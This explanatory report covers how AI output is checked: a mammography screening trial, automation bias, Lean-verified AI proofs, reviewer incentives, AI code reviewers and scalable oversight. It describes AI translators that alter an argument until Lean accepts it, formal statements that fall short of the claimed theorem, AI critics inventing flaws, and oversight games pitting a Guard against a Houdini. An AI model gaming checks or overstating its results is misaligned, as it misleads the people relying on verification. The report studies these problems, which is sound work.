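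Many countries have too few breast radiologists to keep up with screening. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of AI in the German programme, radiologists interpret hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer, and their workload is expected to grow because guidelines now recommend screening for more women in their forties and early seventies.

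### How the trial chose between one reader and two

In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. Recruitment ran from April 2021 to December 2022. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10.

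Transpara also marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or more. Radiologists first looked at each image without the marks, but they already knew the score. They made the final decision in every case. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read, so they could not choose the easier group.

The table shows the first 39,996 women in the AI group, except for 306 whose mammograms Transpara could not score.

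| Risk score | Readers | Women | Cancers found | Women screened per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The score was therefore very good at finding the mammograms that needed more attention. Still, about two thirds of the readings in the AI group were of mammograms scored 1 to 7, and those readings found 6 of the 244 cancers. A programme could save far more work by letting software clear these mammograms without a human reader, but MASAI did not test that.

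### Readings saved and cancers found

The researchers reported results in stages, with a 2023 safety analysis of the first 80,000 women and a final analysis of all participants. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, stresses that the analyses cover different populations and outcomes.

| Measure | Women covered | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|---|
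| Readings, including consensus meetings | First 80,000 | 46,345 | 83,231 |
| Cancers found at screening | First 80,000 | 244 | 203 |
| Women recalled | First 80,000 | 861 | 817 |
| False positives (women recalled who had no cancer) | First 80,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | All | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | All | 82 | 93 |

AI support cut the number of readings by 44.3%, so the same radiologists could have screened about 1.8 times as many women. Lång and colleagues did not measure the time saved, but at an assumed 50 mammograms an hour, it would be about 740 hours, or 4.6 months of one radiologist's work.

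Radiologists found 41 more cancers in the AI group than in the control group, even though 92% of the AI group's mammograms had no second reader. At 0.44 missed cancers per 1,000, removing that reader would have been expected to miss about 16. The difference between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance at that stage. Over the whole trial, radiologists found 29% more cancers in the AI group. The marks may have helped them, or they may have looked harder at mammograms with high scores. Because the AI group had both the marks and the triage, the trial can't show what triage alone would have achieved.

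### Interval cancers

The trial's main outcome was the interval cancer rate, because the number of cancers found does not show how many the readers missed. An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of the last scheduled round. If fewer readings had led radiologists to miss more cancers, the AI group should have had a higher interval cancer rate.

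The measure is imperfect because some interval cancers grow after the mammogram. In earlier studies that Lång and colleagues cite, only about 20% to 30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous image. But both groups should have had about the same number of fast-growing cancers, since the women were randomly assigned.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) reports the final result. Women screened with AI support had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000, 12% fewer than the 1.76 per 1,000 with double reading. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. This met the criterion the researchers had set in advance for accepting the new method, which was to rule out an increase of more than 20%.

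The method passed the test partly because the AI group happened to have fewer interval cancers. If each group had had 88, the upper limit would have been about 34% more, and the method would have failed despite equal results. Interval cancers were rare enough that even a trial of 106,000 women left considerable uncertainty. The result is good evidence against a large harm but does not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* nevertheless reports "fewer missed cancer cases". *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, correctly calls the reduction non-significant.

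Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity, the share of cancers detected, was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% with double reading, a statistically significant difference. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom radiologists cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

Together with the interval cancers, the sensitivity percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, bringing the totals of known cancers to about 420 and 355. Two randomly chosen groups of this size should have had similar numbers of cancers, so many of the 65 extra cancers probably had undetected counterparts in the control group. Finding such cancers sooner helps women whose cancers would have spread, but it harms women whose cancers would never have caused them problems, because they may have treatment they don't need. Later screening rounds should help to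 show how many of the extra cancers were of each kind.

The trial used one centre for all the reading and one type of mammography machine, and 14 of its 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience in breast imaging. It did not assess long-term outcomes or cost-effectiveness, according to an expert reaction in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women*.

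### Why people miss rare targets

Triage also changes how often a radiologist encounters a cancer, which can affect how well they search. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people without special training to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Wolfe's later account, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016), gives the lower rate as 2%.

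Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. People who rarely find a target become less willing to report a doubtful one and stop searching sooner. They also raise fewer false alarms. The effect occurs even when people have unlimited time to look at each image, so it could affect someone reading code or a draft letter as well as an operator watching a live process.

Some of the misses may be mistakes in responding. Fleck and Mitroff replied in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) that people answer too quickly when targets are rare, and catch many of their misses when they can correct their answers.

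Haste of that kind seems less likely to explain the cancers that expert radiologists missed in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013). Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital with 14 participating radiologists, who missed 30% of the seeded cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, a far higher share than in normal work, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in normal work. The setting changed along with the prevalence, but radiologists would presumably try at least as hard when they believed the patients were real.

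MASAI's triage concentrated cancers in a high-score group, where one woman in 14 had one, which should have made radiologists more alert there. They may have become less alert in the low-score group, where one woman in 5,000 had a detected cancer. Detection seems to fall steeply when targets are this rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a computer game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Few of the cancers in MASAI were in the low-score group, so any extra misses there could hardly outweigh the gains elsewhere.

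Recent experiments point to different causes of the low-prevalence effect. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls and regularly asked them whether their minds had wandered. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe studies of road hazards and blood cells in which people became more reluctant to report rare targets only if they were told after each answer whether it was right. Reviewers of AI output seldom get this feedback, so the effect could be weaker for them. But the radiologists studied by Evans and colleagues did not get it on most of their normal work either.

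Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, mixed 50 planted targets into a search task and found that people then detected more of the real ones. The benefit was mostly limited to targets that resembled the planted ones. A programme of seeded errors may therefore train reviewers to find the faults its designers thought of but do little to help them find others. Other remedies for missing rare targets, such as making people wait before they answer, have mostly failed, and keeping reviewers motivated to look for rare errors costs money.

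### When the suggestion is wrong

MASAI's radiologists could see the software's assessment of each mammogram, which creates a risk of automation bias. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested for this bias in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). In their study, 27 radiologists each graded 50 mammograms on the standard scale for breast images, and each mammogram came with a suggested grade presented as an AI system's. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

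| Experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The study compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done with no suggestion. A University of Nottingham pilot study, published in July 2026, tested readers with and without a commercial AI tool. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers examined 60 cases without AI and then again with it six weeks later. For cancers that the tool missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. When the tool raised a false alarm, they wrongly recalled fewer women than they had without it. The readers seem to have been reassured when the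 tool flagged nothing, but to have remained sceptical when it did flag something.

False alarms misled inexperienced readers in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), a study of scans for weak, bulging blood vessels in the brain. These readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 when the AI raised a false alarm. Very experienced readers did not change their ratings. Experience offers some protection, though Dratsch and colleagues' most experienced group still graded most mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong.

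These findings are compatible with MASAI because the researchers chose cases in which the AI was often wrong. Suppose an AI system misses a share m of cancers, and that seeing its output lowers readers' detection of those by 32 percentage points, as in the Nottingham study. If it raises detection of the other cancers by r points, the overall change is

(1 − m) × r − m × 32

A system that misses 10% of cancers breaks even if r is 3.6 points, while one that misses 30% breaks even at 13.7 points. MASAI found a favourable net effect in ordinary screening. The cancers the AI missed may still have been harder for the radiologists to find. Lång and colleagues warn that over-reliance could also grow once radiologists consider the method safe.

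### Could a similar trial test code or text review?

During MASAI, the caseload was stable and the software stayed at version 1.7, but a newer version can score the same images differently. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) found that version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7, but did no better on interval cancers.

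AI-written code changes much faster. At the company that doubled its output, the number of pull requests per reviewer slightly more than doubled, so a 44% cut in reviews would still have left each reviewer with about 15% more than before. Developers also keep switching to new models, which may make different mistakes. Few companies would keep using the same model for a trial as long as MASAI, which took almost five years from enrolling the first woman to the final result.

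Lång and colleagues also knew that the programme normally found about five cancers per 1,000 women, so they could calculate how many women to enrol and plan to consider stopping the trial if the rate in the AI group fell to three. Software teams rarely know what share of their changes are faulty, which depends on the project, the model and what they count as a fault.

A control group would be easier to arrange. Software could randomly assign pull requests to one reviewer or two, much as the hospital's image system assigned mammograms. The company would probably have to assign whole projects rather than single pull requests, because a faulty change can break other people's code, whereas one woman's mammogram doesn't affect another's. If 2% of changes later proved faulty, 4,400 changes in each group would produce about as many faults as MASAI had interval cancers, though randomising by project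 would require more changes.

The hardest condition to reproduce in software is later confirmation. The researchers used biopsies and the regional cancer registry to identify who had cancer, and most women with an interval cancer eventually saw a doctor no matter who had read their mammogram. The closest equivalent in software is a fault that appears after release in a change that reviewers approved. A company could trace each repair back to the change that caused the fault and compare the groups, though this would miss faults nobody had noticed.

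Errors in AI-written text often lead to no later event that researchers can count, because an omission from a summary may never be discovered. To run a similar trial, researchers would have to pay people to compare a random sample of approved summaries with their sources, and those people could miss the same omissions as the first reviewers.

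## Mathematical proofs checked by computer

Unlike an omission in a summary, an error in a mathematical proof breaks a rule of logic, so software can find it before anything goes wrong. This became important on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released AI-generated results on 372 open problems at once. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that people had understood hardly any of the proofs, but was still fairly sure that some of them were right because software had checked every step.

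### How a proof checker works

Mathematicians usually write proofs in ordinary language mixed with symbols, and leave out steps that they expect readers to fill in. A proof checker needs every step. OpenAI used Lean, a programming language in which a person or an AI system writes the definitions, the statement of the theorem and the proof. A small program called the kernel then tests whether each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps, and Lean rejects the proof if any step fails. People therefore have to trust the kernel, but not the AI system that wrote the steps.

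Lean requires precise justification even for obvious facts. *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), by the mathematician Benjamin Friedman, shows an unfinished proof that the square root of 2 is irrational. The proof writes a supposed rational root as a fraction a/b, and Lean underlines in red the line meant to show that a and b have no common factor. The fact is true, but the line doesn't justify it in a form that Lean accepts.

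With a proof checker, a reviewer has to read only the statement of a theorem and the definitions behind it. L, the reviewer time per item, therefore doesn't have to grow with the length of the proof, though computing time still does. In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. The proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean code, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). At the 400 lines an hour used earlier for code inspection, one person would need 43,500 hours to read it, or more than 20 years of full-time work.

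Besides the steps of a proof, the kernel, the axioms and the formal statement need checking. Other programs can recheck a proof in case the kernel has a bug, and Lean's website mentions a public benchmark of such checkers. A proof could also rely on an extra axiom, or on "sorry", a keyword that makes Lean accept a gap. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, which reveals both problems. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes an earlier release whose index gave the axioms and exact location of each main result. To check what the software had proved, a reader had twelve formal statements to read instead of 249 pages.

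### Results with and without formal versions

The October release contained 722 manuscripts. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that an average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and that "many" of the proofs had Lean versions. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarises a report by The Verge, gives OpenAI's figure for those with Lean versions as 300 of 719 manuscripts, or 42%.

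OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day, leaving 719 (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). One contained a sign error, and the other two relied on its faulty construction. Lean would have rejected a formal proof containing that error. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 14 more manuscripts that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research mathematics.

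Mathematicians had to check the 419 manuscripts without a formal version by reading them, often with AI help, or wait for OpenAI to add a formal version. If a specialist could check each manuscript in a 40-hour week, checking all of them would take 16,760 hours, or about eight years of full-time work, but some manuscripts will take much longer than a week.

Unchecked results also depend on one another. The release includes a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues note that this proof uses two other new results from the release, which nobody had confirmed by 10 October. If each of the three papers had an independent 95% chance of being right, the whole argument would have an 86% chance. Formal proofs of all three would remove this problem, because the kernel would check the entire chain.

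For some theorems, a proof is the only possible evidence. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the number ω for which multiplying two n × n grids of numbers takes about n^ω steps when n is large. In October, OpenAI proved that ω is at most 9/4 by giving a faster method, which a programmer could in principle test on examples. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that on 24 November OpenAI proved that no method can do better. Nobody can test every possible method, so confidence in the second result depends entirely on the proof.

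### A true statement of the wrong theorem

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement. It can't check that the statement is what the mathematician meant. Friedman's example is short enough to show the difference. To state in Lean that the square root of 2 is irrational, one can write:

```
theorem sqrt2_irrational : ¬ ∃ q : ℚ, q * q = 2
```

This means that there is no rational number q for which q × q = 2. Now suppose that an AI system writes ℤ, the symbol for whole numbers, in place of ℚ:

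```
theorem sqrt2_irrational : ¬ ∃ q : ℤ, q * q = 2
```

The new statement is true and much easier to prove, because the squares of whole numbers are 0, 1, 4, 9 and so on, which skips 2. Lean would accept a proof of it under the name "sqrt2_irrational", because Lean doesn't check whether a theorem's name matches its statement. But the statement covers only whole numbers, so it leaves open whether some fraction has a square of exactly 2.

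A reviewer who knows the symbols can find this mistake by reading one line. Research theorems are harder to check, because their statements use terms with long definitions, and a wrong definition can make a difficult theorem trivial. Shared definitions make checking easier. One of the October papers takes 199 pages to prove that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a region where mathematicians had been unable to rule them out. Leech and colleagues point out that its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Mathlib, Lean's public library, which leaves little room for rigging. A paper that introduces its own definitions gives the reviewer more to read.

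Four days after the release, when Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By 12 November the Xena Project, a blog about formal mathematics, had found many that did not. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, around 38 (13%) had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, according to the blog's count as quoted by Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026). One paper proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper.

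The Xena Project adds that OpenAI never claimed otherwise and had only published some Lean code with each paper. This is hard to reconcile with Signal Desk's account, in which OpenAI counted 300 "top-line results" as formalised. If 38 of the 290 are left out, about 35% of the 719 manuscripts have a formal proof of their main theorem. The presence of Lean code alone does not show that a paper has been reviewed.

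*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) raises a related problem. An AI system that translates a written proof into Lean succeeds when Lean accepts the result, so it may change the argument until Lean accepts it. The formal proof is then valid, but it doesn't show that the written one is. The paper argues that this happened with OpenAI's earlier result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. It also proves that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities of ordinary language is harder than any problem a computer can solve.

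The theorem about all possible texts doesn't stop a mathematician from checking a particular nine-line statement. If that statement correctly expresses the result and a computer has checked its proof, the result is true even if the written proof has a gap. The gap still matters to people who read the paper to learn its method.

### Understanding a proof that is already correct

The October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture and a Lean version of it. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, so probably no fast method can do it. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, told Aaronson that the paper was "impossible to read" without AI help. Its citations were often irrelevant, and Moshkovitz needed an AI model to assemble one key claim whose parts were scattered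 through the text.

Moshkovitz then spent weeks on the proof with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, other experts, and Subhash Khot, who had posed the conjecture. In November, Moshkovitz gave a three-hour lecture, which Aaronson (2026) describes in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*. The lecture covered the new construction and how it avoids the obstacles that had defeated earlier attempts, but did not reach the soundness analysis, a central part of the proof. Experts did not have to check the proof's correctness themselves because Lean had done so, but the Lean check did little to help them understand the proof. They are still writing more readable versions.

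Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song describe a similar division of work in a November paper on minimum spanning trees, the sets of links with the lowest total weight that connect all the points of a network. Their method, which researchers had sought for decades, uses no randomness, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". Their own part was to verify the argument carefully, then simplify and clarify it. A proof checker can take over only the verification, because simplifying a proof requires someone to decide which idea makes it work.

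Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton think that this human work is what makes a result part of mathematics. In 1979, with Alan Perlis, they argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and reusing it. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) calls the October release "industrial pollution" because it uses up the limited attention that process depends on. Friedman, who is less hostile but agrees in part, believes results that Lean has verified, but regards that belief as an appeal to authority and wouldn't claim to know that the results are true before studying them.

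These objections apply more strongly to the unchecked manuscripts than to the formal proofs. Aaronson notes that a Lean proof meets a higher standard of correctness than journals normally demand, and most readers also take a human referee's approval on trust. A backlog of correct proofs is also less harmful than a backlog of loan applications, since no one is refused anything while a theorem waits years for a reader. It does hold back mathematicians who need to build on work they can't yet follow. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops on understanding AI-generated results. Planet Musings (2026) reports that 32 mathematicians met at Harvard in October to discuss how their field should respond, with working groups on evaluating research and on formalisation.

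### Software with a formal specification

Engineers can also write a formal statement of what a program must do, called a specification, and prove that the program meets it. The proof covers every input the specification allows, not just the ones somebody chose to test. Researchers have used this method for a few critical programs, including CompCert, a compiler for the programming language C.

The shorter a specification is compared with the program, the more reading time it saves. For the zeta function, a mathematician could read nine lines instead of 199 pages. At the company that doubled its output, the median pull request had 61 changed lines, and a complete formal description of a new feature could easily be as long as its code. A reviewer would then have as much to read, in a less familiar language.

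The method suits programs whose purpose is easy to define, such as sorting a list or encrypting a message. It could also suit a translation like the Bun port, where the specification would require the new program to behave exactly like the old one. Such a proof would have ruled out the kind of regression that Bun's tests missed. But someone would first have to formally describe both programming languages and everything outside the program that affects its behaviour.

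A specification can be as misleading as a badly stated theorem. Suppose a bank wants to guarantee that no withdrawal leaves an account overdrawn. An engineer writes in Lean that b − w ≥ 0 for all natural numbers b and w, where b is the balance and w the withdrawal. This statement is always true, because natural numbers can't be negative and Lean computes 3 − 5 in the natural numbers as 0. A customer with €3 could still withdraw €5, leaving the account at zero and the bank €2 short. The engineer should have specified that the program refuses any withdrawal larger than the balance.

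A proof also doesn't cover requirements that the specification leaves out. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study often missed code that broke one of the less obvious requirements of a task. If an engineer overlooked the same requirement when writing the specification, the faulty code could still be proved correct. DeMillo and Lipton list specification among their three main objections to automated proof, and this objection is stronger for software than for mathematics. Mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis means even though no one has proved it, but a company often discovers what it wants from a new feature only after customers have tried it.

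### Hiring decisions and policy advice

An employer can't write a formal statement whose proof would show that an applicant is the best person for a job. People disagree about what "best" means, and the evidence consists of facts about the applicant, which don't follow from axioms. Lean could verify that a ranking follows from a set of scores and weights, but not that the scores measure ability or that the applicant held the jobs on their CV.

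Some narrower requirements are easy to formalise. Software could check every round of hiring against the rule that no group's selection rate should fall below 80% of the highest group's. But an employer could satisfy the rule by interviewing women it does not intend to hire, and a person would have to notice that. Someone also has to decide whether equal selection rates are the right measure of fairness.

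Policy advice combines calculations with forecasts and value judgments. Suppose an AI-written memo advises a city to cut bus fares by 10% because passengers would then make 20% more journeys. A proof checker could confirm that, given these figures, revenue would rise by 8% (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08). It could not confirm the 20% forecast, which depends on how passengers behave, or determine how much revenue the council should give up for quieter roads. If journeys rose by only 5%, revenue would fall by 5.5%, although the proof would still be valid.

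## Using AI to review AI output

Most AI output, unlike a theorem, can't be proven correct by a program, so somebody has to read it. As AI systems make fewer mistakes, human readers find fewer and have less reason to keep looking. Developers are therefore giving part of the reading to other AI systems, which also make mistakes.

### What it costs to motivate a reviewer

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, describe a "human-AI contracting paradox". According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online magazine, they found that the pay needed to keep people reviewing carefully rises sharply as the AI system becomes more reliable.

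A simplified version shows why. Suppose that checking one item costs the reviewer $2 worth of effort, that a check always finds an error if there is one, and that the reviewer earns a reward R only for finding an error. If a share p of items is faulty, checking pays only when

p × R ≥ $2

The reward must therefore be at least $40 when 5% of items are faulty and $2,000 when 0.1% are.

The employer's average cost in this version is still $2 per item, because it rarely pays the larger reward. But the reviewer's income depends heavily on chance. Someone who checks 1,000 items a month at an error rate of 0.1% would earn nothing in 37% of months, and would be tempted to report doubtful cases as errors.

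Costs rise much faster if the employer can see only whether the final work is correct. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) analyses this case. A reviewer who checks nothing still earns the reward whenever the AI system was right, so checking affects pay only on faulty items. The reward must again be $40 or $2,000, but the employer now pays it on almost every item.

At an error rate of 0.1%, such an employer spends $2,000 per item, or $2 million for each error prevented, which is worthwhile only if an error costs more than that. The effort itself would be worthwhile for any error that costs more than $2,000, so errors that cost between $2,000 and $2 million are worth catching but too expensive to pay someone to catch. Yin and colleagues prove that no payment rule based only on accuracy avoids this problem. As errors become rarer, the pay needed to sustain a given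 level of effort grows without limit.

The model assumes that reviewers care only about money and effort. Real reviewers may also take pride in their work or fear blame. Knowledge at Wharton doubts that professional norms are enough when AI rarely fails, but it does not measure how much they help.

An employer can also reduce the cost by learning where the AI system tends to fail. Suppose 10 of 1,000 items are faulty. If the errors could be anywhere, the reward for finding one must be $200. If all ten fall within a recognisable group of 50 items, the error rate in that group is 20% and a reward of $10 is enough. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon calls knowing when to let AI take a task and when to step in "an incredibly powerful skill". This skill may remain useful when reading every item is no longer practical, but it depends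 on failures being predictable.

### Planted threats in airport screening

If an employer plants errors for reviewers to find, a reviewer's reward no longer depends on how reliable the AI system is. With errors planted in 5% of items, a careful reviewer finds something in about one item in 20, however good the AI system becomes. A $40 reward for each planted error found then justifies a $2 check and costs the employer an average of $2 per item.

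Yin and colleagues suggest planting errors by either altering correct AI output or reusing mistakes that people have already corrected. Reused mistakes should be harder for reviewers to recognise as plants, because the AI system really made them. However, the paper's experiments use simulated workers who respond to pay exactly as the theory predicts.

Airports have tested human screeners this way for decades with Threat Image Projection, which typically adds images of threats to the X-rays of 1% to 4% of bags. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) examined how 728 screeners at a European airport responded to about 1.2 million of these images over four years.

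They compared the scores with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of these items. A screener whose score on planted images was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. The scores are therefore some evidence of how well a screener detects real threats. But they were higher than the covert-test results, so a screener who catches 90% of planted images probably catches less than 90% of real threats. An earlier study found that about a third of the planted images at one airport looked unrealistic.

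Measuring one person takes many planted items. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 per screener were enough for a rough comparison, as long as the images remained challenging. Meeting a stricter standard, suitable for deciding who needs retraining, took an average of 214. An office reviewer who reads 32 items a day, 3% of them planted, would need about five months to see 100 planted items.

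The study didn't compare screeners who saw planted images with screeners who didn't, so it is better evidence that planting measures attention than that planting maintains it. The case that planting maintains attention rests mainly on the low-prevalence effect, since planting makes targets less rare. Airports also limit how long screeners have to concentrate. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that the EU allows screeners only 20 minutes of image inspection at a time. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, describes a study in which detection began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high.

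Planting test threats can also create a false sense of safety. When a screener reports a threat and the system indicates that it planted nothing, the screener may wrongly conclude that the bag is harmless. Buser and colleagues therefore recommend keeping covert tests. An employer that plants faults in AI output would have the same problem if reviewers came to assume that every fault was planted.

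### When skipping the check pays

Employers may prefer not to pay for review at all. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the cost of automating a task is falling quickly while the cost of verifying the result remains tied to human time. They sort work into four zones:

| | People can afford to verify it | People can't afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
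| Hard to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

The Runaway Risk Zone is the dangerous one, because a company can profit from releasing work nobody has verified while other people bear much of the harm. Suppose a firm earns $30 from each AI-drafted contract, and a lawyer's check would cost $25 and catch every fault. One draft in 1,000 contains a fault that does $100,000 of damage, of which the firm must pay $10,000. The average damage is $100 per draft, but the firm's share is $10. The firm therefore makes an average of $20 per draft without the check and $5 with it.

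If the firm were liable for the full $100,000, it would lose $70 on each unchecked draft, so it would pay for the lawyer. Catalini and colleagues therefore want liability rules that make firms pay for rare, severe failures. Such rules work only if the victim can discover the fault and trace it to the firm.

Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of capable reviewers to shrink. People become experts partly by doing routine work, and companies are automating that work. Meanwhile, existing experts turn their knowledge into training data for the systems that may replace them.

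This is a theoretical model, not a measurement of how much unverified work companies release. Its prediction of a widening gap assumes that verification will remain laborious, but proof checkers have already greatly reduced the work in mathematics. AI reviewers could do the same elsewhere if people had good reason to trust them. But Catalini and colleagues think that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because both systems may miss the same errors.

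### AI code reviewers

AI reviewers were tested on code early on. In 2024, OpenAI described CriticGPT, a model that critiqued ChatGPT's code to help people judge it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites that work among evidence that AI critiques help people find flaws, but notes that critics can also invent problems. Reviewers have to spend time investigating an invented problem before they can dismiss it.

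AI reviewers have since become routine on GitHub. In *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) studied 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 open-source projects. They divided each project's history into three periods: before any generative AI reviewer took part, after the first language model began commenting, and after the first AI agent joined. Unlike the earlier models, an agent can look up other parts of the project and run tools before it comments.

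The projects adopted AI reviewers in three ways. The table shows how long reviews took per thousand changed lines.

| Pattern of adoption | Share of projects | Pull requests with an AI agent reviewer, third period | Days per thousand lines, first period | Change by third period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 46% | 36% | 8.5 | −2.5 |
| Early, heavy use of language models | 22% | 93% | 5.4 | −0.1 |
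| Rapid move to agents | 32% | 76% | 10.4 | −4.5 |

The first and third groups became significantly faster. But the measure divides waiting time by the size of the code change, so a pull request with five times as many lines counts as five times faster for the same one-day wait. Zhong and colleagues found that, in those two groups, reviews involving agents were associated with larger code changes, which may account for some of the gain.

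They found no matching improvement in quality, which they judged by six warning signs in the review process, such as a very large change or a missing description. At least one sign appeared in 69% to 76% of the pull requests that only people reviewed in the second and third periods, and in a larger share for most combinations of people and AI.

The difference came mainly from a sign called "Review Buddies", which applies when the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. It appeared in 16% of human-only reviews and averaged 53% where agents took part. A project that sends everything to one AI reviewer will trigger this sign even if that reviewer is excellent. Relying on a single reviewer is a risk, but the study did not count the defects that got through, so it does not show that AI reviewers missed more bugs.

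In 75% to 95% of the recorded reviews that an agent started or that involved several agents, the agents took over the inspection and posted a summary, and a person replied with one short comment. In one example, the person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project merged the change. The person may have read the code as well as the summary, but this looks more like sign-off than independent review.

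Reid and colleagues consider software an exception among the jobs agents do, because programs can check much of the output and errors show up quickly. In law, a qualified person has to assess the work. Results from code review therefore probably overstate how dependable AI reviewers would be on legal advice or long-term plans.

### Overseeing a more capable system

An AI reviewer, like a human one, may have to judge work by a more capable system. Researchers in scalable oversight look for methods that let a weaker reviewer supervise a stronger system. In debate, one of the best-known methods, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Researchers hope that a judge who couldn't find a flaw unaided will recognise it when the opposing system points it out.

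*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded what judges believed before a debate, so that prior knowledge would not count as a benefit of debating. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain that still left them wrong more than four times in ten. On related topics it rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which could easily be chance. Weaker AI judges did not improve.

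Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked how the chance of successful oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play four games in which an overseer, the Guard, tries to defeat an opponent, the Houdini. They then gave each model Elo ratings, the system used in chess, for each role. The Guard's chance of winning is

P = 1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

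where G and H are the two players' ratings at that game. A Guard wins half the time against an equally rated Houdini, 24% of the time when rated 200 points lower, and 9% when rated 400 points lower.

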